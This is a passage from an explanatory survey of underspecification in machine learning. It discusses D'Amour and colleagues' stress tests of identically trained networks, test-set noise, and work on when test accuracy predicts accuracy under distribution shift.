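| Transmission rate $\beta$ | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| Days infectious $D$ | 2 | 20 |
| Early growth per day | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| $R = \beta D$ | 1.2 | 3 |
| Growth per day when 99% are still susceptible | 0.094 | 0.0985 |
| Growth per day when 95% are still susceptible | 0.070 | 0.0925 |
| Infected at the peak | 1.5% | 30% |
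| Infected at some point | 31% | 94% |

A health service could probably cope with a peak of 1.5%, but hardly with one of 30%. The growth rates eventually separate, so the data contain some information about the difference. But when 1% of the population has been infected, the rates are still so close that ordinary errors in the case counts could hide the gap.

The pipeline's forecast depends on the starting values of $\beta$ and $D$. Every combination of the two with the right growth rate fits the early data about equally well, so the fitting program stops near whichever it reaches first. If it starts with a long duration, it will tend to forecast a large epidemic. When D'Amour and colleagues drew the starting values from different distributions, they got different distributions of forecasts. Running the program many times would therefore show that the forecast is uncertain, but the share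 of runs that predict a large epidemic is not the probability of one.

More case counts from the same early weeks would help very little. Other data, such as records of how long patients stay infectious, would resolve the ambiguity, because $D$ and the growth rate together determine $\beta$. D'Amour loosely compares this to a lack of identification in causal inference, where several causal explanations fit the same observations. In the epidemic model one can see which quantity is missing, but it is much harder to know what to measure for a deep network, because its millions of weights have no such meaning.

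### Random features and a shift aimed at one network

The second example is a theoretical model of neural networks that have more weights than training examples. It has one hidden layer:

$$f_W(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \theta_j\, \sigma(w_j \cdot x)$$

The first-layer weights $W = (w_1, \dots, w_N)$ are random and stay fixed, and $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function. Training adjusts only the second-layer weights $\theta_j$. Researchers call this a random-feature model because the hidden units compute random features of the input. It is simple enough that they can derive its test error mathematically when the numbers of input dimensions, hidden units and training examples are all very large and in fixed proportion to one another.

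In this limit, the test error depends on those proportions and hardly at all on the particular random weights, so two networks trained on the same data with different seeds have nearly the same test error. D'Amour and colleagues show that the two networks' errors on individual inputs can still be nearly unrelated, although their outputs are related because both approximate the same true function. If $e_1(x)$ and $e_2(x)$ are the differences between each network's output and the true value, the average of $e_1(x)\,e_2(x)$ over the inputs is close to zero. Knowing that the first network's output is too high for some input therefore gives almost no information about the second network's error.

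They then shift the inputs slightly in a way designed to harm one network. Its error roughly triples, while the other's barely changes. Nobody could have foreseen this difference from the in-distribution test, because both networks had the same score.

A simplified case makes the mechanism visible. Suppose each network's error is a linear function of the input, $e(x) = a \cdot x$, and the $d$ inputs are independent with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The mean squared error is then $\|a\|^2$. If every input moves by a fixed vector $v$, it becomes

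$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(a \cdot (x + v))^2\bigr] = \|a\|^2 + (a \cdot v)^2$$

An adversary who knows the first network's error vector $a_1$ can choose $v$ to point in the same direction. A shift of length $\sqrt{2}$ then adds $2\|a_1\|^2$ to the first network's error, which triples it. If the second network's vector $a_2$ is perpendicular to $a_1$, then $a_2 \cdot v = 0$ and its error stays the same. The shift is also small. For $d = 1{,}000$, a typical input has a length of about 32, and the shift is less than 5% of that.

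The effect of a shift depends on its direction. A shift of the same length in a random direction would add an average of only $2\|a\|^2/d$ to the error, which is 0.2% of the original error for 1,000 inputs. Ordinary shifts, such as a new camera or a new hospital, aren't chosen to harm one particular network, so the result doesn't show that they triple a model's error. The theoretical model also assumes inputs with no preferred direction, whereas real images are highly structured. Real networks, unlike the theoretical model, train all their layers.

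The example proves that networks that differ only in their random weights can have equal test error and still perform very differently after a small shift.

### Genetic risk scores

The epidemic and the random-feature model are artificial, but the third example uses real patients. A polygenic risk score predicts a trait from many places in the genome where people differ, called variants. Usually it is a weighted sum,

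$$\text{score} = \sum_j b_j\, g_j$$

where $g_j$ is the number of copies of variant $j$ that a person carries (0, 1 or 2) and $b_j$ is a fitted weight. D'Amour and colleagues predicted intraocular pressure, the pressure inside the eye, with data from UK Biobank, a large British collection of health and genetic records.

People inherit DNA in long stretches, so variants that lie close together usually pass from parent to child together. In a given population, many of them are nearly interchangeable as predictors, so if one of them affects the eye, it is hard to identify from the data. Geneticists therefore group such variants into clusters and keep one representative of each. This experiment had 4,054 variants in 129 clusters, an average of about 31 per cluster.

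The researchers built 1,000 predictors, each with a different set of representatives. One set came from the rule in PLINK, a widely used genetics program, and the others were chosen at random. For the experiment, the researchers defined a "British" group and a "non-British" group. They fitted the predictors on people in the "British" group, then tested them on other people from that group and on the "non-British" group.

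The predictors performed almost equally well on British data, with the PLINK set slightly ahead of the random ones. Their performance varied far more on the non-British group, where the PLINK set was no better than the rest. The rank correlation between performance on the two groups was only 0.135, so a developer who picked the best predictor on the British test would have done little better than chance at picking a good one for the non-British group.

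The near-duplicates explain this. How closely two variants go together depends on a population's history, so a variant that is a good stand-in for its neighbour in one population may be a poor one in another. An invented case with one variant that affects eye pressure and two stand-ins shows how large the difference can be:

| | Correlation with the causal variant, British | Correlation, non-British | Share of its effect captured, British | Share captured, non-British |
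|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-in A | 0.95 | 0.90 | 90% | 81% |
| Stand-in B | 0.95 | 0.30 | 90% | 9% |

The share captured is the square of the correlation. British data give no reason to prefer A to B, and the pipeline must make such a choice for every cluster with several variants.

A pipeline that always uses PLINK's rule returns the same predictor every time, so it isn't underspecified in the sense of giving random results. This doesn't make the predictor more likely to transfer to other populations, because the rule resolves the ambiguity without any information about them. Its predictor did no better on those populations than random choices did.

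Underspecification also can't explain every difficulty that risk scores have in new populations. It accounts for the differences between the 1,000 predictors, but not for a loss they all share. Such a loss could occur if variants are rarer in the new population or if living conditions affect the trait differently there.

Despite the low correlation, test performance may still be useful in general. The 1,000 predictors were nearly equal on British data by design, so their ranking probably depends partly on which patients happened to be in the test set. This alone would weaken any correlation with a second test. The correlation could be much stronger among models with clearly different test scores.

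## Stress tests of identically trained networks

In a deep network, unlike in the epidemic model, nobody can work out on paper what the training data leave undetermined. D'Amour and colleagues therefore trained the same network many times, checked that the copies were equally accurate, and then tested them on behaviour that the ordinary test doesn't cover. They did this for photographs, retinal scans, skin conditions, text and hospital records. The evidence is much stronger in some cases than in others.

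### The procedure

The experiments in the November 2020 preprint by D'Amour and colleagues follow roughly the same steps:

1. Fix the training data, the network design and all the training settings.
2. Train the network repeatedly, changing only the random seed, in some cases just for fine-tuning.
3. Measure every copy on the in-distribution test and confirm that the scores are nearly equal.
4. Run every copy on stress tests, each of which checks something a user would need.
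5. Compare how much the copies differ on the stress tests with how much they differ on the ordinary test.

"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" uses three kinds of stress test. One of them, the stratified test, divides the test data into subgroups and scores each one separately. Suppose 900 of 1,000 scans come from an old machine and 100 from a new one. One network is right on 90% of the scans from each machine, and another is right on 92% of the old machine's scans but 72% of the new one's. Both are 90% accurate overall, so only the separate scores show the difference between them.

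A shifted test uses data whose distribution differs from that of the training data. The tester can alter existing inputs and keep their labels, as in ImageNet-C, or collect new data by a different method from the original.

A contrastive test compares a network's outputs within matched sets of inputs that differ in one respect, such as two sentences that are identical except that one uses "he" and the other "she". If that difference should not affect the output, the test needs no labels, because any change in the output is a fault.

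D'Amour and colleagues look for three signs of underspecification. First, the copies should differ more on the stress test than on the ordinary test. Second, a copy's ordinary test score should be a poor guide to its stress test score. Third, the copies should differ systematically in how they behave, not just make scattered errors on different inputs. The second sign is weak evidence by itself, because the protocol requires all the copies to have nearly the same ordinary test score, so their ranking on that test is mostly luck and can't predict much.

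### How much spread a limited test set produces

Size can mislead too, because small test sets exaggerate the differences between networks. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, worked out by how much. Let $\varepsilon_i$ be the share of training runs that get test image $i$ wrong, and let $n$ be the number of images. Then, approximately,

$$\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(\text{measured error})}_{\text{on the test set}} \;\approx\; \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true error})}_{\text{on unlimited data}} \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$$

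An image adds nothing to the last term if every network gets it right, and adds the most if half of them get it wrong. Networks of equal quality will still get different scores, because each happens to get different images right.

Jordan trained a small residual network on CIFAR-10 with 60,000 different seeds. Average accuracy was 94.42%, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 percentage points apart. The standard deviation was 0.15 points, but he estimated that it would be only 0.033 points with unlimited test data. He also split the test set in half and selected the quarter of the networks that did best on one half. On the other half, their accuracy was only 0.02 points above the average for all the networks, so selecting seeds by test accuracy gave almost no improvement on other images.

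He then trained 1,000 18-layer networks on ImageNet. The estimated true standard deviation was 0.034 points on the standard test images, 0.071 on ImageNet-V2 and 0.257 on ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings of the same classes. Variance was also much higher on two other shifted datasets than on ImageNet-V2. These results support the central claim of D'Amour and colleagues with far more training runs than they had, and with the noise from the limited test set removed. But the differences are modest. With a standard deviation of 0.257 points, the best and worst of 50 networks would typically be a little over one point apart.

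The formula also gives a check on other experiments. If the average accuracy is $a$, the last term can't exceed $a(1-a)/n$. A measured spread well above the square root of this limit must come at least partly from real differences between the networks.

### Photographs

The largest vision experiment used 50 copies of a 50-layer residual network (ResNet-50), trained on ImageNet from different seeds. A second used 30 copies of BiT, a larger network that Google had pretrained on 300 million images. The BiT copies all started from the same pretrained weights, but each used a different seed for fine-tuning. The weights that were not pretrained started at zero in ten copies, at random values from a uniform distribution in another ten, and at random values from a Gaussian distribution in the other ten. Differences in the BiT copies' results may therefore not come from the seed alone.

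D'Amour and colleagues tested both groups on four corruptions from ImageNet-C at the highest intensity, and on ObjectNet. ObjectNet shares 113 classes with ImageNet and consists of photographs by Amazon Mechanical Turk workers of household objects in unusual positions, from odd angles and against varied backgrounds. The table gives average accuracy and standard deviation. The values in the "noise limit" columns come from the formula above, using 50,000 images for ImageNet and its corrupted copies and about 18,600 for the shared ObjectNet classes.

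| | ResNet-50: accuracy | Standard deviation (points) | Noise limit | BiT: accuracy | Standard deviation (points) | Noise limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 | 0.19 | 86.2% | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 | 0.18 | 55.5% | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| Low contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 | 0.13 | 46.2% | 1.9 | 0.22 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 | 0.13 | 51.5% | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| Brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 | 0.22 | 72.3% | 0.2 | 0.20 |
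| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 | 0.32 | 52.0% | 0.5 | 0.37 |

The paper's clearest result is for pixelated images, where the standard deviation of accuracy across the 50 networks is about 24 times as large as on ordinary images and 13 times as large as test-set noise could explain. If the accuracies follow a bell curve, the best and worst networks would be about 11 percentage points apart on pixelated images, although their accuracies on ordinary images are nearly the same.

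Few people would use a network that is right on only a fifth of its inputs, so the BiT results matter more in practice. BiT's accuracy on low-contrast images averaged 46.2% with a standard deviation of 1.9 points, which suggests a gap of nearly 8 points between the best and worst of 30 networks. More pretraining data and a larger network greatly improved accuracy on every test but did not reliably reduce the spread, which was smaller than ResNet-50's for pixelation and more than twice as large for contrast.

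ObjectNet is much weaker evidence that the copies differ. For ResNet-50, the spread of 0.2 points is below the noise limit, so the networks may be equally good on these photographs. BiT's spread of 0.5 points is somewhat above the limit, so the real standard deviation could be perhaps 0.3 points. Brightness is also weak evidence for both models. Large differences between copies therefore appeared on some kinds of shift but not on others, and there was little difference on ObjectNet, which has the most natural photographs.

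All the copies also shared most of the accuracy loss under shift. Pixelation lowered the accuracy of the ResNet-50 networks by an average of 56 points, compared with a standard deviation of 2.4 points between them. A developer who picked the best of the 50 would still have a network that handles pixelated images badly.

### Retinal scans

For the first medical case, D'Amour and colleagues started from one set of pretrained weights and fine-tuned ten copies of a network that detects diabetic retinopathy from photographs of the retina. They compared the copies' AUC on the ordinary test set and then separately for each type of camera. One camera type was missing from the training data, so the per-camera comparison was both a stratified test and a shifted test.

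The ten networks had similar AUCs on the ordinary test set but differed more on images from the unseen camera. There were only 287 of these images, compared with 3,712 in the ordinary test set, so some extra spread was to be expected. D'Amour and colleagues compared the two standard deviations, allowing for the uncertainty in each, and got a one-sided p-value of 0.007. A difference this large would be rare if the true values were equal.

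The test isn't conclusive. Jordan's argument implies that a small sample makes the spread larger on average, as well as harder to measure. If the ten networks were equally good on unlimited data, their scores would vary about 3.6 times as much on 287 images as on 3,712, because noise shrinks with the square root of the sample size. A better comparison would repeatedly draw 287 random images from the familiar cameras and measure the spread in each draw.

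The calibration results are harder to dismiss. D'Amour and colleagues plotted predicted probabilities against actual disease rates for two of the ten networks. The two curves were nearly identical on images from a familiar camera, but their shapes clearly differed on images from the unseen camera. AUC depends only on how a network ranks patients, so two networks can have the same AUC despite such a difference. A clinic that refers every patient with a predicted risk above 30% could refer very different numbers of people depending on which of the two networks it installed. But a comparison of two networks can't show how common such differences are.

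Variation between seeds also affects comparisons between methods. If two copies of the same medical-imaging network can differ significantly, a significant difference between two different networks may come only from their seeds. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) added this variation to an existing statistical framework and used simulations to measure how much more evidence researchers need to claim that one model outperforms another.

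### Skin conditions

D'Amour and colleagues' own analysis shows that the second medical case is the weakest in the paper. They fine-tuned ten copies of a network that identifies skin conditions from photographs and compared the copies' accuracy by skin type, which doctors classify on a six-point scale from I (lightest) to VI (darkest).

The copies varied more within some skin types, particularly II and IV, than on the whole test set. An auditor could therefore have concluded that one copy treated patients with different skin types more equally than another, even though both came from the same pipeline. But type II had only 437 test images and type IV had 798. With 437 images, the small sample alone could produce a standard deviation of up to 2.4 points.

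To check for this, D'Amour and colleagues used a permutation test:

1. Measure how much the ten networks' accuracy varies within a skin type.
2. Shuffle the skin-type labels among the images, so that each group keeps its size but contains random images.
3. Measure the variation again and repeat many times.
4. Count how often a random group shows at least as much variation as the real one.

Random groups of the same size varied about as much as most of the real skin types, a comparison that the retinal case lacks. Type IV was the possible exception, with a p-value of 0.03. But D'Amour and colleagues call the analysis exploratory, and four independent tests with no real effects would produce at least one p-value of 0.03 or lower about 11% of the time.

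The test measures only whether the random seed changes accuracy within a skin type, so it doesn't show that the networks are equally accurate across skin types. If every network were ten percentage points less accurate on dark skin, the test would not detect the gap.

### Gender and occupation in language models

The text experiments used BERT, a Google language model that learns during pretraining to fill in missing words. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained it five times with different seeds, then fine-tuned each model 20 times for each task. With the resulting 100 networks per task, they could separate the effects of the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed, which they couldn't do in the experiments with BiT and the medical images.

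One task was to rate how similar two sentences are. For the stress test, the researchers had the networks compare a sentence about someone in a given occupation, such as a nurse, with the same sentence about a woman and about a man. If a network rates "a nurse is walking" as closer to "a woman is walking" than to "a man is walking", it associates nurses with women. The researchers measured the difference between the two ratings for many occupations and calculated its correlation with the actual share of women in each, according to US labour statistics. A correlation near zero would mean that the network's gender associations are largely unrelated to these statistics.

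A second task was to work out whom a pronoun refers to. In "The engineer told the client that she needed more time to finish the design", the context indicates that "she" is the engineer. A network that relies on gender statistics may choose the client because most engineers are men. The researchers again calculated how closely the network's behaviour followed the share of women in each occupation.

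| | Ordinary test score | Correlation with occupational statistics | Share of the variance between pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence similarity | 0.87 to 0.90 | 0.3 to 0.7 | about 29% |
| Pronouns | 0.960 to 0.965 | 0.26 to 0.51 | about 25% |

The ordinary score is correlation with human ratings on the sentence similarity task and accuracy on the pronoun task. Earlier research on pronouns had found correlations from 0.31 to 0.55 across different types of system, and changing the seed of a single system produced about as wide a range.

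The last column follows from the preprint's analysis of variance, which compares the differences between the five groups of 20 with the differences inside them. Its F statistics are 9.66 for sentence similarity and 7.91 for pronouns. With five groups and 100 networks, the share of the variance that lies between groups is

$$\frac{4F}{4F + 95}$$

If the pretraining seed had no effect, about 4% of the variance would still fall between the groups by chance, and the probability of an F statistic this large would be below 0.0001 for either task. The pretraining seed therefore still influences how much a network relies on gender after fine-tuning. A developer who downloads a single pretrained model and fine-tunes it repeatedly would see most of the variation in these tests, but not the part due to the pretraining seed.

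Ordinary test performance gave little warning. Its rank correlation with the gender measure was only about 0.2 for sentence similarity and 0.1 for pronouns.

This is good evidence of a systematic difference, though the exact ranges are less certain. The pronoun test covers only 60 occupations, so a different list can noticeably change the correlation. All the networks were tested on the same occupations, so some of their differences may be particular to this list. Five pretraining runs are also too few to estimate accurately how much pretraining seeds matter.

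The correlations were positive in every run, though the seed affected how strongly a network followed the occupational statistics. The training text probably makes the association useful for prediction, which would push every network towards it. If so, choosing a better seed could reduce the problem but not remove it.

BERT also illustrates why the protocol requires equal test scores. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise sentences with the same meaning. The smaller model's test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but only 0.21 after correction for the limited test set. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08. Its training was unstable, so some runs were worse than others, but a developer could identify those with an ordinary test and discard them. That would not have helped in the gender tests, where all the networks had good scores.

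### Shortcuts in language inference

In natural language inference, a network reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Networks often learn shortcuts for this task, such as predicting that the second sentence follows if it repeats words from the first, because that is usually true in the training data.

D'Amour and colleagues again fine-tuned 100 BERT networks and tested them on two collections of difficult examples. The first, HANS, consists of sentence pairs for which the shortcut fails. For example, "The lawyer who met the judge resigned" contains the words "the judge resigned", but it says that the lawyer resigned. The second collection tests for particular weaknesses. Some of its examples require the network to understand numbers or antonyms, while others add misspellings or irrelevant phrases, such as an obviously true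 statement that contains a negation.

The five groups of networks with different pretraining seeds were statistically indistinguishable on the ordinary test (p ≈ 0.2). They differed on HANS (p ≈ 0.001) and on the tests in the other collection. They differed even on an ordinary test with kinds of text missing from the fine-tuning data, such as other genres, which is a mild shift that many products would encounter.

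The networks' ranking on the ordinary test did not predict their ranking on most of the stress tests well. The rank correlation was about 0.07 for HANS. It was highest, at about 0.4, for misspelled text, perhaps because those sentences are otherwise the same as in the ordinary test.

These experiments best satisfy the criterion of systematic differences, because luck in individual fine-tuning runs can't explain a consistent difference between groups of 20 networks. It is less clear what the scores mean for ordinary writing. HANS consists of sentences generated from templates, so a network that handles one grammatical pattern incorrectly will fail on many nearly identical sentences. This makes the differences on HANS look larger than they would be in text where the pattern is rare.

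### Hospital records

The last deep-network case is a system that predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. It processes a patient's electronic record in time order and estimates every six hours whether an injury will occur within the next 48 hours. The records contain blood test results as well as when and how often doctors ordered the tests. Routine blood tests usually follow a daily schedule, so a test in the middle of the night may mean that a doctor was already worried.

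A network can use this timing to predict well at the hospitals it was trained on. But the timing reflects staff habits as well as the patient's condition, and another hospital may have a different schedule. The network may also be relying on signs that a doctor already suspects a problem, as networks can with surgical ink in photographs of skin, even though it is meant to warn the doctor first.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 networks that scored similarly on the ordinary test, then altered the test records. They first changed the time of day of the recorded events, and then also removed the results of all but a basic set of blood tests, which hides much of the information about what doctors chose to order. The patients' actual outcomes stayed the same.

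The networks' performance varied more on the altered records than on the originals, so some networks depended more on ordering patterns than others. Predictions for individual patients were also compared between two networks of the same design that differed only in their seed. Altering the records caused each network to switch some patients between "at risk" and "not at risk", but the two networks did not switch all the same patients.

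The 15 networks, however, used three designs of recurrent network with five seeds each, so they were not identically trained, and the spread across all 15 reflects both design and seed. This still counts as underspecification, because a developer would have had little reason to prefer one design to another based on the ordinary test. But only comparing networks of the same design isolates the effect of the seed, and five runs per design is a small sample.

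The altered records are also artificial, because the experiment changes the timing of tests and leaves everything else alone. At a real hospital with a different schedule, the timing would still be related to how ill patients are. The experiment shows that the networks depend on timing to different degrees, but not how much their accuracy would differ at another hospital.

### What the choice of seeds leaves out

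Small subgroups can exaggerate the spread, but the experiments may also understate it because they held some sources of variation fixed. The copies of BiT, the retinal network and the skin network each shared one set of pretrained weights. If the pretraining seed mattered as much for them as it did for sentence similarity in BERT, holding it fixed would remove about 29% of the variance and so lower the standard deviation by about 16%. This effect is modest, though it could be larger or smaller for images. All three experiments also kept the network design and nearly all the training settings fixed, although a developer could often change these without affecting the test score.

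The estimated standard deviation is also less precise with fewer networks. Its standard error is about 10% of the estimate with 50 networks and about 24% with ten, the number used in the two medical-imaging cases. With ten, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate. Training more networks would make the estimate more precise but would not correct for a small test set, since all of them would still be tested on the same 287 images from the unseen camera.

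Identically trained networks do not always differ widely under shift. Koh and colleagues found an average standard deviation of 2.6% on shifted data and 2.0% on ordinary test data in WILDS, after leaving out two datasets whose shifted scores come from small subgroups. They suggest this may be because WILDS provides training data from several sources and a shifted validation set for choosing between models. The networks in the 2020 experiments were chosen without such a set, so their selection did not favour copies that would do well on the stress tests.

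## When test accuracy predicts accuracy under shift

In the stress tests by D'Amour and colleagues, copies of a network with equal test scores could perform quite differently on other data. The results of a much larger study, *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), seem to conflict with this. Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on shifted data against its accuracy on the ordinary test. For many shifts, the points lay almost exactly on a line. If that were always so, a developer who wants a model that copes with shift could pick the one with the best test score.

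### The line

The line is straight only after a change of scale. Going from 98% to 99% accuracy removes half of a model's errors, while going from 50% to 51% removes hardly any, so Miller and colleagues stretch the scale near 0% and 100%. They use $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian, and fit

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{shift}}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{test}}) + b$$

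*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) later fitted $a = 0.842$ and $b = -0.216$ for the newer photographs in CIFAR-10.1. With these values, models with test accuracies of 80%, 90% and 95% would get about 69%, 81% and 88% of the new photographs right. Every model does worse on the new photographs, but their order hardly changes.

The $R^2$ in the table is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for, measured on the stretched scale.

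| Training data | Shifted data | $R^2$ | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1, newly collected photographs | 0.995 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | the same test images with fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| CIFAR-10 | the same test images with Gaussian noise | 0.44 | – |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, newly collected photographs | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images | later years | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife photographs | cameras in new places, pretrained models | 0.881 | 66 |
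| Wildlife photographs | cameras in new places, models trained from scratch | 0.536 | 63 |

The models included convolutional networks, transformers and much older methods such as nearest neighbours, which gives an image the label of the most similar training images. On CIFAR-10, changing a model's size, stopping its training early or using as little as 1% of the training data moved it along the line but not away from it.

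### Why copies can still differ

These results are compatible with large differences between retrained copies, because $R^2$ depends on how varied the models are. Suppose shifted accuracy has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across a large collection of models, and $R^2$ is 0.99. The remaining 1% of the variance corresponds to a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Among 50 models with identical test accuracy, the best and worst would then typically be almost 7 points apart under shift. A developer can use the line to choose between a model with 80% test accuracy and one with 95%, but not between 50 copies that all have 76%.

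Miller and colleagues see no clear contradiction between the 2020 experiments and their own. They also found a lot of scatter on some ImageNet-C corruptions. ImageNet accuracy predicted accuracy on ObjectNet, where the 50 copies in the stress tests barely differed.

The clearest exception to the linear trend is Camelyon17, a dataset from WILDS in which a model decides whether a small patch of tissue contains tumour. The shifted images come from a hospital that is not in the training data and that stains and scans its slides differently. Among models with 95% test accuracy, accuracy on these images ranged from about 50%, or chance, to 95%. Strong data augmentation only reduced the scatter, and pretraining on ImageNet did not strengthen the correlation. Accuracy still varied widely between models when the researchers averaged each model's results over ten training runs, so random seeds alone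 don't explain the differences.

### What kind of shift keeps the line straight

Miller and colleagues describe a simple case in which the line follows mathematically. There are two classes, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, and the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution around $y\mu$ with variance $\sigma^2$ in each of $d$ directions. For a linear classifier with weights $\theta$,

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{test}}) = \frac{\theta \cdot \mu}{\sigma \|\theta\|}$$

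The shift replaces $\mu$ with $\alpha\mu + \beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction of length 1, and $\sigma$ with $\gamma\sigma$. Substituting these values gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{shift}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{test}}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta \cdot \Delta}{\|\theta\|}$$

The last term is the deviation from the line. When the number of dimensions $d$ is large, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given $\theta$, so $\theta \cdot \Delta / \|\theta\|$ is only about $1/\sqrt{d}$. In the researchers' simulation with 100,000 dimensions, a classifier with 95% test accuracy should get about 87.5% under shift, give or take one point. But someone who knows $\theta$ can choose a $\Delta$ that points in the opposite direction. The classifier's accuracy under shift then falls far below the line, much as one network's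 error tripled in the random-feature example.

The points should therefore fall on a straight line if the shift is unrelated to how the models differ. They scatter when the shift changes something that only some models rely on, which may be what happens with the stains in Camelyon17.

Gaussian noise weakens the linear relationship between test accuracy and accuracy under shift. Natural images vary much more in some directions than in others, and a classifier can give large weights to directions with little variation. Noise of equal strength in all directions obscures the signal in those directions, so it does the most harm to classifiers that depend on them. When Miller and colleagues used noise that varied in the same way as the CIFAR-10 images, the $R^2$ of the linear fit rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

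Pretraining can also change the relation between test accuracy and accuracy under shift. On satellite images, fine-tuned networks followed the same line as networks trained from scratch, but on wildlife photographs they followed a different one. Networks trained on ImageNet that classified CIFAR-10 images without fine-tuning lost less accuracy on the newer photographs than the usual line predicts. These networks had never trained on CIFAR-10, which suggests that part of the usual loss comes from fitting peculiarities of its training images.

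### Estimating shifted accuracy without labels

To check whether a shift follows the line, a developer needs labelled shifted data, which are often unavailable. Baek and colleagues found a substitute in agreement, the share of inputs for which two networks predict the same class. Wherever accuracy followed a line, agreement between networks followed one with almost the same slope and intercept. Where accuracy was scattered, agreement was too. This leads to a simple procedure:

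1. Measure the accuracy of several networks on ordinary labelled test data.
2. For each pair of networks, measure agreement on the ordinary data and on unlabelled shifted data.
3. Fit a line to these pairs of values on the stretched scale. If they don't lie close to a line, the estimate is unreliable.
4. Use this line to convert each network's test accuracy into an estimate of its shifted accuracy.

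For a network with 95% test accuracy, the agreement line predicts 88.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with fog. The line through the true accuracies predicts 87.4%.

The table shows the average error, in percentage points, of a refined version that also uses each network's agreement with the others under shift. One alternative counts the predictions whose confidence exceeds a threshold fitted on ordinary data. The other uses a network's average confidence to estimate its accuracy, which would work if the network stayed calibrated.

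| Shift | Agreement | Confidence threshold | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1.11 | 1.21 | 4.51 |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 1.45 | 1.78 | 4.47 |
| Satellite images | 1.30 | 1.53 | 2.89 |
| Camelyon17 | 5.47 | 11.93 | 13.30 |
| Wildlife photographs | 4.95 | 12.12 | 4.46 |

Average confidence did slightly better than agreement on the wildlife photographs, and the threshold did better on ImageNet-V2. The main advantage of agreement is the check in step 3, which would have warned a developer about both Camelyon17 and the wildlife photographs. A developer with only one network can use copies saved during its training, which gave average errors of 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNet-V2.

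Baek and colleagues cannot fully explain why the two lines match, and they found the match only in neural networks, not in methods such as random forests. If all the networks relied on the same shortcut, they could give the same wrong answers, and the estimate would probably be too high.

### When higher test accuracy comes at a cost

Sometimes accuracy under shift falls as test accuracy rises. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, took ten networks trained on Camelyon17 with different seeds and retrained only the final layer of each, varying the seed and stopping after one to ten passes through the data. They also trained groups of 24 final layers with a penalty that pushed the layers in each group to use different features.

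For nearly all of the ten networks, final layers with higher test accuracy tended to do worse on the new hospital's images. The trend was faint with ordinary training, where test accuracy varied little, and obvious with the penalty. It disappeared when Teney and colleagues plotted all ten networks together and kept only the ordinary layers trained for ten passes. Those layers formed a vertical line because their test accuracy was nearly equal but their accuracy under shift was very different. They argue that earlier studies missed such trade-offs by comparing too narrow a selection of models.

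A vertical line is a sign of underspecification, and a falling one is a sign of structural failure, as with the surgical ink in the skin photographs. Teney and colleagues found falling patterns, to varying degrees, on four of five further datasets. Researchers use all of these datasets to study shift, so the result doesn't show how common trade-offs are elsewhere.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with many irrelevant features can be enough to produce a negative correlation between test accuracy and accuracy under shift.

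### Is the difference between copies just noise?

On ordinary test data, most of the difference between copies is luck with a limited test set, as Jordan's CIFAR-10 runs showed. He also explains why some luck is unavoidable. Consider the images that 30% to 40% of separately trained networks classify as a cat. He builds on an earlier finding that about 30% to 40% of these images really are cats. The networks must therefore disagree about them, and each network gets a different part of them right. For tasks with two classes, Jordan proves that networks with this property and equal true accuracy will have measured error rates with an average variance of

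$$\frac{\text{average error rate}}{2n}$$

on a test set of $n$ images. With an error rate of 10% and 300 images, the standard deviation is 1.3 points, so the best and worst of ten equally good networks would typically be about 4 points apart. He checked the formula on 511 ways of dividing the CIFAR-10 classes into two groups, and it matched the measured spread closely.

The networks are equally good only if training has gone far enough. After four passes through the data, the true standard deviation was 0.52 points, compared with 0.03 after 64 passes. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024) repeated the analysis for a faster training method, with 10,000 runs per setting. Although this method needs at most 20 passes, the true variance was at most a fifth of the measured variance in every setting. This suggests that the true variance depends on how close training has come to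 its final result, not on the number of passes.

After Jordan corrected for the size of the test set, his ImageNet networks still varied much more in accuracy on drawings and other shifted images than on the standard test images, so luck doesn't explain the differences. He writes that the reason is unknown. Underspecification would produce this pattern, because the training data may largely fix a network's accuracy on photographs but leave its behaviour on drawings undetermined.

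### Retraining a speech model

Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, found much larger differences in speech recognition. They adapted Granite-Speech-2B, a language model with an audio encoder, to 460 hours of clean audiobook recordings from LibriSpeech, using a different seed for each of six runs. All six started from the same weights, so the seed affected little besides the order of the data and the dropout.

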